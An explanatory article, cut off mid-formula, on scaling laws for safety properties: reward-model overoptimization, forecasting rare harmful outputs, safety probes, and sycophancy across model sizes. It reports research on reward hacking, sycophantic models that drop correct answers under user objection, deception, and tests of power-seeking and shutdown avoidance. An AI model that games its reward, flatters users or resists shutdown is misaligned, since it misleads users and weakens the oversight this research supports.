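# Scaling laws for safety-relevant properties of AI models: reward overoptimization, sycophancy and adversarial robustness

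## What a scaling law is, and why Anthropic looks for them in safety

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a measured quantity from the size of an AI model, the data or computing power used to train it, or some other kind of effort. The best-known scaling laws concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict text, and its prediction error, called its loss, falls along a very regular curve as the model, its training data and its computing budget grow. Before paying to train a far more expensive model, a developer can train a few small ones, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate how well the larger model will predict text.

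Low prediction error does not make a model safe. Safety researchers also want to know whether a larger model will flatter its users more (sycophancy), whether it will be harder for attackers to trick (adversarial robustness), and how far a developer can train it against an imperfect measure of quality before its real quality drops (reward overoptimization). If these properties followed laws as regular as the one for loss, developers could predict problems in advance. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer differs between properties.

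### Power laws and merely smooth curves

Most of the famous scaling laws are power laws. A power law is a relation of the form

y = a·x^k

in which x might be the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers that training sets), y its error, and a and k constants that a researcher fits to measurements. The exponent k is the percentage change in y for a one per cent change in x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + k·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope k. Hence the usual test: plot the measurements on axes where each step multiplies by ten instead of adding ten, and see whether the points lie on a line.

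Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters gets 20% of a test wrong and a model with 10 billion gets 15% wrong. A power law through these two points cuts the error by a quarter with every tenfold increase in size. Its exponent is log 0.75 / log 10, or about −0.125, and it gives errors of 11.3% at 100 billion parameters and 8.4% at 1 trillion. Subtracting five percentage points with every tenfold increase fits the same two points exactly, but gives 10% and 5% at those sizes. This second trend is just as smooth, but it bends downwards on logarithmic axes. At 100 billion parameters the two rules differ by little more than one percentage point, which noise could easily hide. At 10 trillion the power law gives an error of 6.3%, while the subtraction rule gives zero.

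A smooth trend need not be a power law, and a short run of data is often not enough to tell whether it is one. Many safety measurements are also rates, which cannot exceed 100%. A rising power law in a rate must therefore break down at some point, and researchers may have to transform the rate before the data form a straight line.

The horizontal axis needs as much care as the vertical one, because it determines what a scaling law can forecast. Model size is the most common choice. Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), reflects both model size and the amount of training text, while other studies hold the model fixed and vary only the data. Studies of reward overoptimization use the amount of optimization, and studies of adversarial robustness often use the attacker's effort. The axis can also show the number of queries that users send to a finished model. Researchers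 can use a law in model size, if it holds, to forecast the behavior of models that nobody has built yet, and a law in queries to forecast how an existing model will behave under heavier use.

### Anthropic's argument and its critics

In 2019, several of the people who later founded Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worked out scaling laws for language models, and the results helped justify the cost of training GPT-3. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applies the same thinking to safety. The company expected AI to become far more capable within years and believed that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well. It concluded that safety researchers must work with "frontier" models, the most capable of their day.

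Several reasons support that conclusion. Some of the worst problems, such as a system deceiving the people in charge of it, may arise only near human-level ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge. If large models turn out to be dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from studying them. And since the worry is about future systems, researchers "need to understand how safety methods and properties change as models scale".

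One way to study that change is to deliberately train harmful tendencies, such as deception, into small models, which are too weak to do damage. In the best case, Anthropic hoped to get "detailed quantitative models of how these tendencies vary with scale", which researchers could use to anticipate a sudden dangerous failure.

In the same document, however, Anthropic divides possible futures into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, according to how hard safety turns out to be, and warns that the most pessimistic might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe, or it may be capable enough to recognise a test. In the second case, a researcher could plot a safety property across five model sizes, find steady improvement, and be badly wrong about the sixth. Anthropic concluded that developers should act as if they may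 be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

Critics objected that an abrupt failure leaves no trend to extrapolate. Language models, for example, had scored close to zero on three-digit addition and then got about 80% right after a slight increase in size. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, researchers can't foresee them from small models, and building the next model to study it is itself the risky step. These critics saw the unpredictability as a reason to wait, and one wanted Anthropic to stop scaling until it could explain how new abilities had appeared between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

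Anthropic staff conceded much of this. They thought it very possible that safety properties would change abruptly, and said they weren't confident about when. But they expected some continuity, because even the jumps researchers had seen between model sizes tended to happen over order-of-magnitude changes in compute. They also suggested early signs to look for. A model might try to deceive people before it was any good at it, and the probability of a deceptive answer might rise gradually long before the model was likely to give one.

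The point about compute helps only developers who train and test models inside that tenfold gap. The point about probabilities seems more useful to me, because the probability of a behaviour can grow smoothly even when the behaviour seems to appear suddenly.

 

### Forecasting rare behaviours from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on such probabilities. They did so because a developer tests a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but the public then sends it billions. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in testing but will almost certainly occur after release.

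Their central quantity is the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. But if the same query is sampled many times, even one that the model nearly always refuses may occasionally produce a harmful answer. Every test query therefore has an elicitation probability, including those that have not yet produced the behaviour, and a researcher can ask how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

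Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Q(100) then marks off the top 1% of queries and Q(1,000) the top 0.1%. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then borrow from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three standard patterns. If the pattern is the one known as Gumbel, the share S of queries that score above ψ obeys, far enough out in the tail,

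log S = aψ + b

where a is negative, because fewer queries clear a higher bar. By definition the share of queries above the threshold for Q(n) is 1/n. Putting 1/n in place of S gives −log n = aψ + b, and so ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints this step with the opposite sign on b, a slip.) The definition of the score also means that −log p equals e^(−ψ), and therefore

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

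This is a true power law in n with the exponent 1/a. Since a is negative, −log Q(n) shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows, and Q(n) rises towards 1. The theory does not guarantee the Gumbel pattern, which Jones and colleagues motivated by analogy with the scaling laws for loss and then checked against data.

Suppose a test puts Q(100) at 0.0001 and Q(1,000) at 0.001. In base-ten logarithms, −log Q has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Under the power law, −log Q changes by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries, so it falls to 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.69 at 100,000. A value of 1.69 corresponds to a probability of about 2%. So a developer whose worst test query drew the harmful answer once in a thousand tries should expect about one query in 100,000 similar ones to draw it once in fifty tries. The power law applies to −log Q, not to Q itself.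 Assuming that Q would keep growing tenfold would give a forecast of 10% at 100,000 queries and an impossible 1,000% at ten million.

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and measured how likely each query was to elicit one specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for the corresponding base models, which had learned only to predict text. Across all these settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The paper also reports a figure of 86%, but only for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries instead of a line to the extreme ones, underestimated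 the danger about twice as often.

The average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were within one order, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny. But tiny probabilities add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data, where the total risk could be high even though no single query was especially dangerous.

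They also tried the method on behaviour that occurs without an attacker provoking it. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When they combined the answers to sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

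The method fits its line to only the ten highest scores, so luck in the choice of test queries can move the forecast a lot. It also relies on the test queries and the later ones coming from the same distribution, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. The experiments extrapolated over three orders of magnitude at most, while going from a thousand queries to a billion takes six. The most important limit is that the law describes one finished model and can't be used to forecast the next, so it doesn't resolve the critics' worry that models may change abruptly with size.

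### Laws for a monitoring tool

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) again plots model size on the horizontal axis. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers passing through the network as it processes text, and flags things like harmful requests. Probes take little compute to run, but each new model needs a new one, and until now a safety team had to train the probe to find out how well it would work.

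Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples, on six tasks ranging from spotting false statements to spotting disguised harmful requests. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random harmless example above a random harmful one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0. On false statements, with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family (half a billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). The family's seven models lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with an exponent of −0.22, which means each doubling of size multiplied the error by about 0.86.

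The effect of labels is smooth too, but it is not a power law. Wu and Wei fitted

E = F + (0.5 − F) · B / (B + D√N)

where F is the lowest error that a model of that size can reach, D the number of labels, N the size in billions of parameters, and B a constant. With no labels the error is 0.5, and with very many it settles at F. On logarithmic axes the result is a curve that is flat at both ends. The larger the model, the sooner its curve comes down: fitted separately, the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance to its floor, and the largest needed 240.

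The forecasting test is better evidence. Wu and Wei fitted both laws to the smaller models in a family and recorded a prediction for the next larger one before measuring it. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. How accurate that is depends on the model, because a miss of 0.02 is small relative to an error of 0.18 but about a third of an error of 0.056. The claim that every family follows a power law is also weaker than it sounds, because there were only two OLMo-3 models and any two points lie on a straight line.

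This is encouraging for people who monitor models, because harmful content seems to become easier to detect inside a model as the model grows. But the law describes a safety method, and it doesn't show whether larger models behave better or worse. Its constants also differ between model families. Doubling the model's size multiplied the error by 0.86 in Qwen2.5, by 0.93 in Ministral-3, and by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, a newer family from the same developer as Qwen2.5. A team that had studied only Qwen2.5 would have underestimated how quickly the error falls with size in Qwen3.5.

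### Why size and compute are unstable yardsticks

The same difficulty affects forecasts of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that training compute is no longer enough to indicate what a model can do, and credits rapid algorithmic progress for the modest compute that recent Claude models needed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his argument and the disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOPs to train, including some that set performance records. The largest models may have used more, but ranking these models by compute would still give a poor idea of their abilities.

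Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the effect as a shift of the whole curve, where better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the shift on small models by combining the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOPs, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. That budget is ten million times smaller than 10^26 FLOPs, so the split between data and recipes may differ at the frontier.

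Loss reflects improvements in data and algorithms that a parameter count leaves out, and Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But loss is limited as a horizontal axis because it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and to act as an assistant. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's o3 but a lower score, 137 to 149, though the testing conditions varied.

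The second stage of training matters at least as much for safety, because a model learns there how to treat the people it talks to. Two models with the same size and loss can differ in the behaviour a researcher wants to forecast. Within a family of models trained the same way, a researcher can attribute a trend to size with some confidence. But across models from different years, data, algorithms and later training change along with size, and a researcher cannot separate their effects by fitting a curve to the results.

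## Experiments with a known true reward: optimizing against a reward model

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly, so its score is only a proxy reward. Overoptimization begins when further increases in the proxy reward lower the real quality of the answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

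Fitting a curve to overoptimization takes many measurements of real quality, and human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used an artificial reward as the ground truth instead. This also let them change one thing at a time.

### A model in place of the human judges

Gao and colleagues took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth, the gold reward. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (Two smaller ones did little better than chance and lay off the trend, so the researchers left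 them out.)

They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways, recording the gold score throughout. In best-of-n, the model generates n answers and the proxy is used to select the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy rated highest was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, its top choice was a muddled sentence about a tornado. The proxy scored this answer far above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold score was −0.34. Of 30,000 answers, the top choice was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, and the scaling laws describe averages over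 many questions.

### Measuring the amount of optimization

The horizontal axis is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the starting model's. If P(x) is the probability of answer x after optimization and Q(x) its probability before, then

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is an exact formula. An answer that outscores a share u of all answers becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely to come out, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers gives

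KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The KL divergence is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues used d = √KL as their measure of distance.

KL distance is a reliable measure of the amount of optimization only within a single method. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, because some of the changes it makes to the model are unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL.

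### Two laws with a peak

Let R be the gain in gold reward over the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α is the benefit of optimizing and β is how quickly overoptimization eats into it.

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance, so the decline is slower.

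For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n (invented values), the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 1,400. Drawing more answers than this reduces the gain, which falls to zero at d = 5. Reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so best-of-n users are much more likely to lose some of the gain than all of it.

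Neither formula is a power law, because a power law can't rise and then fall. Only the start of the best-of-n curve resembles one, since for small d the gain is close to αd, which is a power law in KL with an exponent of one half. For reinforcement learning, the researchers also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d. This required an extra constant, and the best-fitting exponents were so small that the result was nearly the logarithm. The logarithmic version has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimization.

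The coefficients change roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, not as a power law, so each tenfold increase in parameters shifts them by a similar amount. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit all sizes and only β changed. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and held up better under optimization. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found a similar trend in a more realistic setting. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the score by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

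The best evidence for the best-of-n law is that Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000. This sixtyfold increase in n raises d, the law's own unit, only from 2.4 to 3.2. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which matters in practice because that score is the one developers can see.

A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting version. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold reward at a given KL distance from the starting model, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings.

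Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If a developer splits the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy for each, the final gold reward is higher by β·d·log k under the reinforcement learning law. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They had no gold model, so they measured summary quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

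Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew, often peaking after only a quarter of the training data. The formula d(α − β log d) fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

### Whether larger models exploit a proxy more

Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found little sign that the larger one was better at finding the proxy's weaknesses. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimization, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists other studies with results in both directions, including one in which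 more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards more.

Rafailov and colleagues found the reverse. Their smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and their largest was the most resistant to overoptimization. In their methods, however, the language model also acts as its own reward model, so making it larger improves both.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using another language model as the judge. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at around step 130 of 460, the 4-billion-parameter model at around step 320, and the smaller two near the end. With judges that answered immediately, larger models scored higher. The early peak may mean that larger models find a judge's flaws sooner. It doesn't directly contradict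 Gao and colleagues, who measured distance in KL rather than training steps.

The story experiments by Raychev and colleagues also suggest that a developer cannot rely on test accuracy alone to pick a reward model. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but usually trained worse writers. Even within one judge's training, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced better results than a later one with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had some evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, and these results weaken that idea.

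### Why the gold reward falls

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. For example, a proxy that scores every answer exactly ten points too high still ranks them perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that the outcome depends on how the proxy's error relates to the behaviour that optimization favours. For best-of-n and similar methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible curves: the true reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

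Random error alone gives the steady rise. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution. Among answers with proxy score s, the average gold reward is

m + (s − m) · V/(V + N)

where m is the overall average, V the variance of the gold reward and N the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. Noisier proxies waste more of the effort, but the fraction is always positive, so the gold reward keeps rising. This is called regressional Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues connect it with the α term.

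They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps. On this reading, β measures how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers, which would explain why β shrinks as proxies get larger.

The classification they use has two other kinds. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For instance, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the model actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws may break down for models that can.

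Noise in the proxy reward can also do more damage if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied this case. Suppose the starting model's chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, so rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A model that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average reward by at least a point, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.013 nats. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in a million answers, the gain is as large and the divergence is about 0.00003 nats. A KL penalty can't prevent this, and the proxy reward can climb without limit while true quality stays at the starting model's level. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, however, loosening the penalty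 makes true quality grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two public reward models and found mostly light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, unless OpenAI's reward models were different. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the quality of the answer.

One of their examples shows how little dependence it takes. Let quality follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers, but for those between −1 and 1 it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality. Answers with a proxy score of at least 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, but those with a score of at least 3 average only 0.34. Most of the top scores belong to mediocre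 answers that got lucky. (With extreme selection the average approaches 1, not 0 as the paper has it, but it never grows beyond that.)

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no comparably simple law for how α and β vary with the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, and training on the same data four times didn't help. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

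Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the missing law. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the best achievable gain is of the order of

√min(log M, K)

They assume that the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove two upper bounds on the gain.

The limit on gains from optimization follows from a standard inequality in information theory. For any positive t, a model within K nats of its starting point can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

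The number of comparisons limits how much true reward optimization can gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so picking one of the others yields only the average reward in expectation. At best, optimization finds the top answer among those 2M. The highest of m normal draws with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and only a share p of the answers will suit a given prompt, so the ceiling is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

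A developer can get close to both ceilings by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives their full ranking, and having the model choose the best suitable one. Since log √M is half of log M, this falls short of the ceilings by at most a factor of about √2 when the numbers are large. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. The law gives the height of the peak but not the shape of the decline after it.

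To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M from 600 to 300,000, and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit of this reward had an R² of 0.992 against √log M, 0.990 against log M, 0.803 against √M and 0.571 against M.

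So the data rule out a power law with exponent one half or one, but at this proxy size they barely distinguish √log M from log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. Tests on the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies, with noiseless labels, favoured √log M. Each fit rests on ten points. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so more comparisons always meant more varied prompts.

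If the law is right, extra data helps very little. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies √log M by only 1.4. Multiplying it by 1.4 again would take about 60 billion comparisons.

### The gold model is not a person

These laws describe how one model's scores diverge from another's. The gold model also makes errors, and a proxy trained on its labels may share them. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiment leaves out is the gap between labels and what people actually want. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human preferences to future work.

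The story experiments suggest the gap may be large. Raychev and colleagues' gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. In one of their runs, 94% of the stories the model wrote at its highest-rated stage began with the same line, which few human readers would welcome. When the researchers used a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, the story produced with the supposedly better kind of judge won in only 42.

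Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, also used a model as the final judge, but their proxies were simple automatic rules like those in many real systems. They trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to either answer or refuse when given an image and a question. One rule checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. With this rule, the judge found reward hacking (a high score without doing the task properly) in 42.6% of outputs at 2 billion parameters, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. With a better rule, which also looked for keywords from a reference answer, the rate fell from 25.5% for the smallest model to 11.9% for the largest.

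Larger models hacked less, but under the first rule nearly all of the improvement came below 8 billion parameters. On logarithmic axes, the slope is about −0.58 from 2 to 8 billion parameters and −0.03 from 8 to 32 billion, so these points do not follow a power law. At 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of the answers were still worse than those the model gave before reinforcement learning.

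## Comparisons across model sizes: does sycophancy grow with scale?

A model is sycophantic if it gives an answer because that answer matches the user's stated view. To find out whether larger models do this more, researchers mostly ask existing models of different sizes the same questions, which is much cheaper than training models for the purpose.

### The original finding

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022). In its tests, an invented user gives a short biography that reveals a view on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asks a multiple-choice question on the subject. The score is the share of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the answer matching the user's view than to the alternative. The questions have no agreed answer, so a model that ignored the biography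 should match the user on about half of the agree-or-disagree questions.

According to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. The trend continued up to 52 billion parameters and was similar with and without reinforcement learning from human feedback. The similarity was surprising because base models are not rewarded for pleasing users. Perez and colleagues suggested that base models learn this behaviour from online discussions between people who agree with each other.

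Perez and colleagues found the direction of the trend across a few model sizes, but they did not fit a formula that could predict how sycophantic the next model would be.

### Confirmations and a failed replication

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on the same three sets of questions. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. These are probably percentage points, since the paper measures sycophancy as a percentage of answers, but the paper doesn't specify the unit. Either way, the growth per tenfold increase in size fell by about half, from roughly 22% to 11%.

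Later training mattered at least as much as size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's agreement by 26.0%. Wei and colleagues also gave the tuned models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model almost always rejected these sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user was introduced as a mathematics professor and agreed with them.

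Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy fairly well with a small amount of training. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, and added a user who agreed or disagreed with each claim regardless of its truth. They removed claims that the model could not judge correctly on its own, since these would only have taught it to guess. Training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. It lowered agreement with the user on opinion questions by 4.7% to 10.0%. The larger models became almost perfect on the false sums, but the smallest model began to accept all of them.

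Canale found that sycophancy also rose with size in a third model family, the Qwen2.5 base models. On the questions from Perez and colleagues, agreement rose from 61% at 0.5 billion parameters to 96% at 72 billion, mostly because of the political questions. A power law through these two points would give an impossible 118% at 720 billion parameters.

OpenAI's base models did not become more sycophantic with size. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) tested them on the questions about AI language research, and the average probability of the answer matching the user's view stayed near 50% at every size. Two models that OpenAI had trained further, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored over 90%. An earlier one, text-davinci-001, scored only about 60%, so further training does not always make a model this sycophantic.

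In the discussion that followed, readers proposed three explanations for the difference from Anthropic's results:

- **The statistic.** Perez and colleagues counted the questions on which the matching answer was more probable, while nostalgebraist averaged its probability. A model that always gives the matching answer a 60% chance scores 100% on the first measure and 60% on the second. But when nostalgebraist recalculated the results with the first measure, they barely changed.
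- **The prompt.** Anthropic's prompt ended with the words "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist had left out. Adding them moved one base model from 53.7% to 56.7% and another from 53.5% to 52.6%, far too little to explain the gap.
- **Hidden assistant training.** Anthropic had sometimes trained models to imitate a polite assistant before reinforcement learning began, so its "base" models might not have been true base models. Perez replied that the study had not used this step.

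The remaining suspect is the text that the base models learned from, which neither company has published.

### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that much of the disagreement in this field comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints (models saved at different stages of training), all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In some tests, the user made a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before asking the question. In others, the user objected after the model answered.

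Every base model moved towards the claimed answer, and moved more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was nearly always wrong. But some of this movement isn't deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which mentions B without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

The pattern was different when the user objected to an answer. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers, while every model with later training abandoned them more often than its base. Even on the fifth of questions where they had been most confident, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers. Objections that named another answer had a larger effect. "I think the answer is X" changed 61–100% of correct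 answers when it came as a reply, but only 12–52% when it came before the question.

The tests by Perez and Wei measure whether a model defers to a claim, while some of the studies that attribute sycophancy to later training measure whether it gives in to objections. This difference reconciles many of the results, but not those for OpenAI's base models, which were given the same kind of test as Anthropic's.

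Studies also disagree about whether sycophancy starts with post-training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that base models generally gave in to hints, mislabelled examples and invented earlier answers much less than tuned models did. But Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints and found that most were already sycophantic before post-training began. Post-training changed the rate of sycophancy by a median of 11 percentage points, upwards in some models and downwards in others.

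A difference in design may explain the conflict. Huang and Cai used moral questions and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, whereas Yao and colleagues used factual questions and tested whether each model kept its own correct answer. A base model may be more likely to change a verdict that it did not produce.

Huang and Cai's results also bear on the puzzle about training text. In one model, OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion overturned more verdicts than a neutral remark did. The gap was 24 percentage points before the training data included text containing instructions, and 59 points within 2,000 training steps of that change. So a base model can pick up assistant-like habits from its data. However, deference to an opinion stated in the question itself, the kind Perez and colleagues measured, hardly changed at that point.

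### How two measures can give opposite trends

A count of changed answers mixes two quantities, which Yao and colleagues measure separately. The lead is how strongly the model favours its own answer before the user suggests another:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

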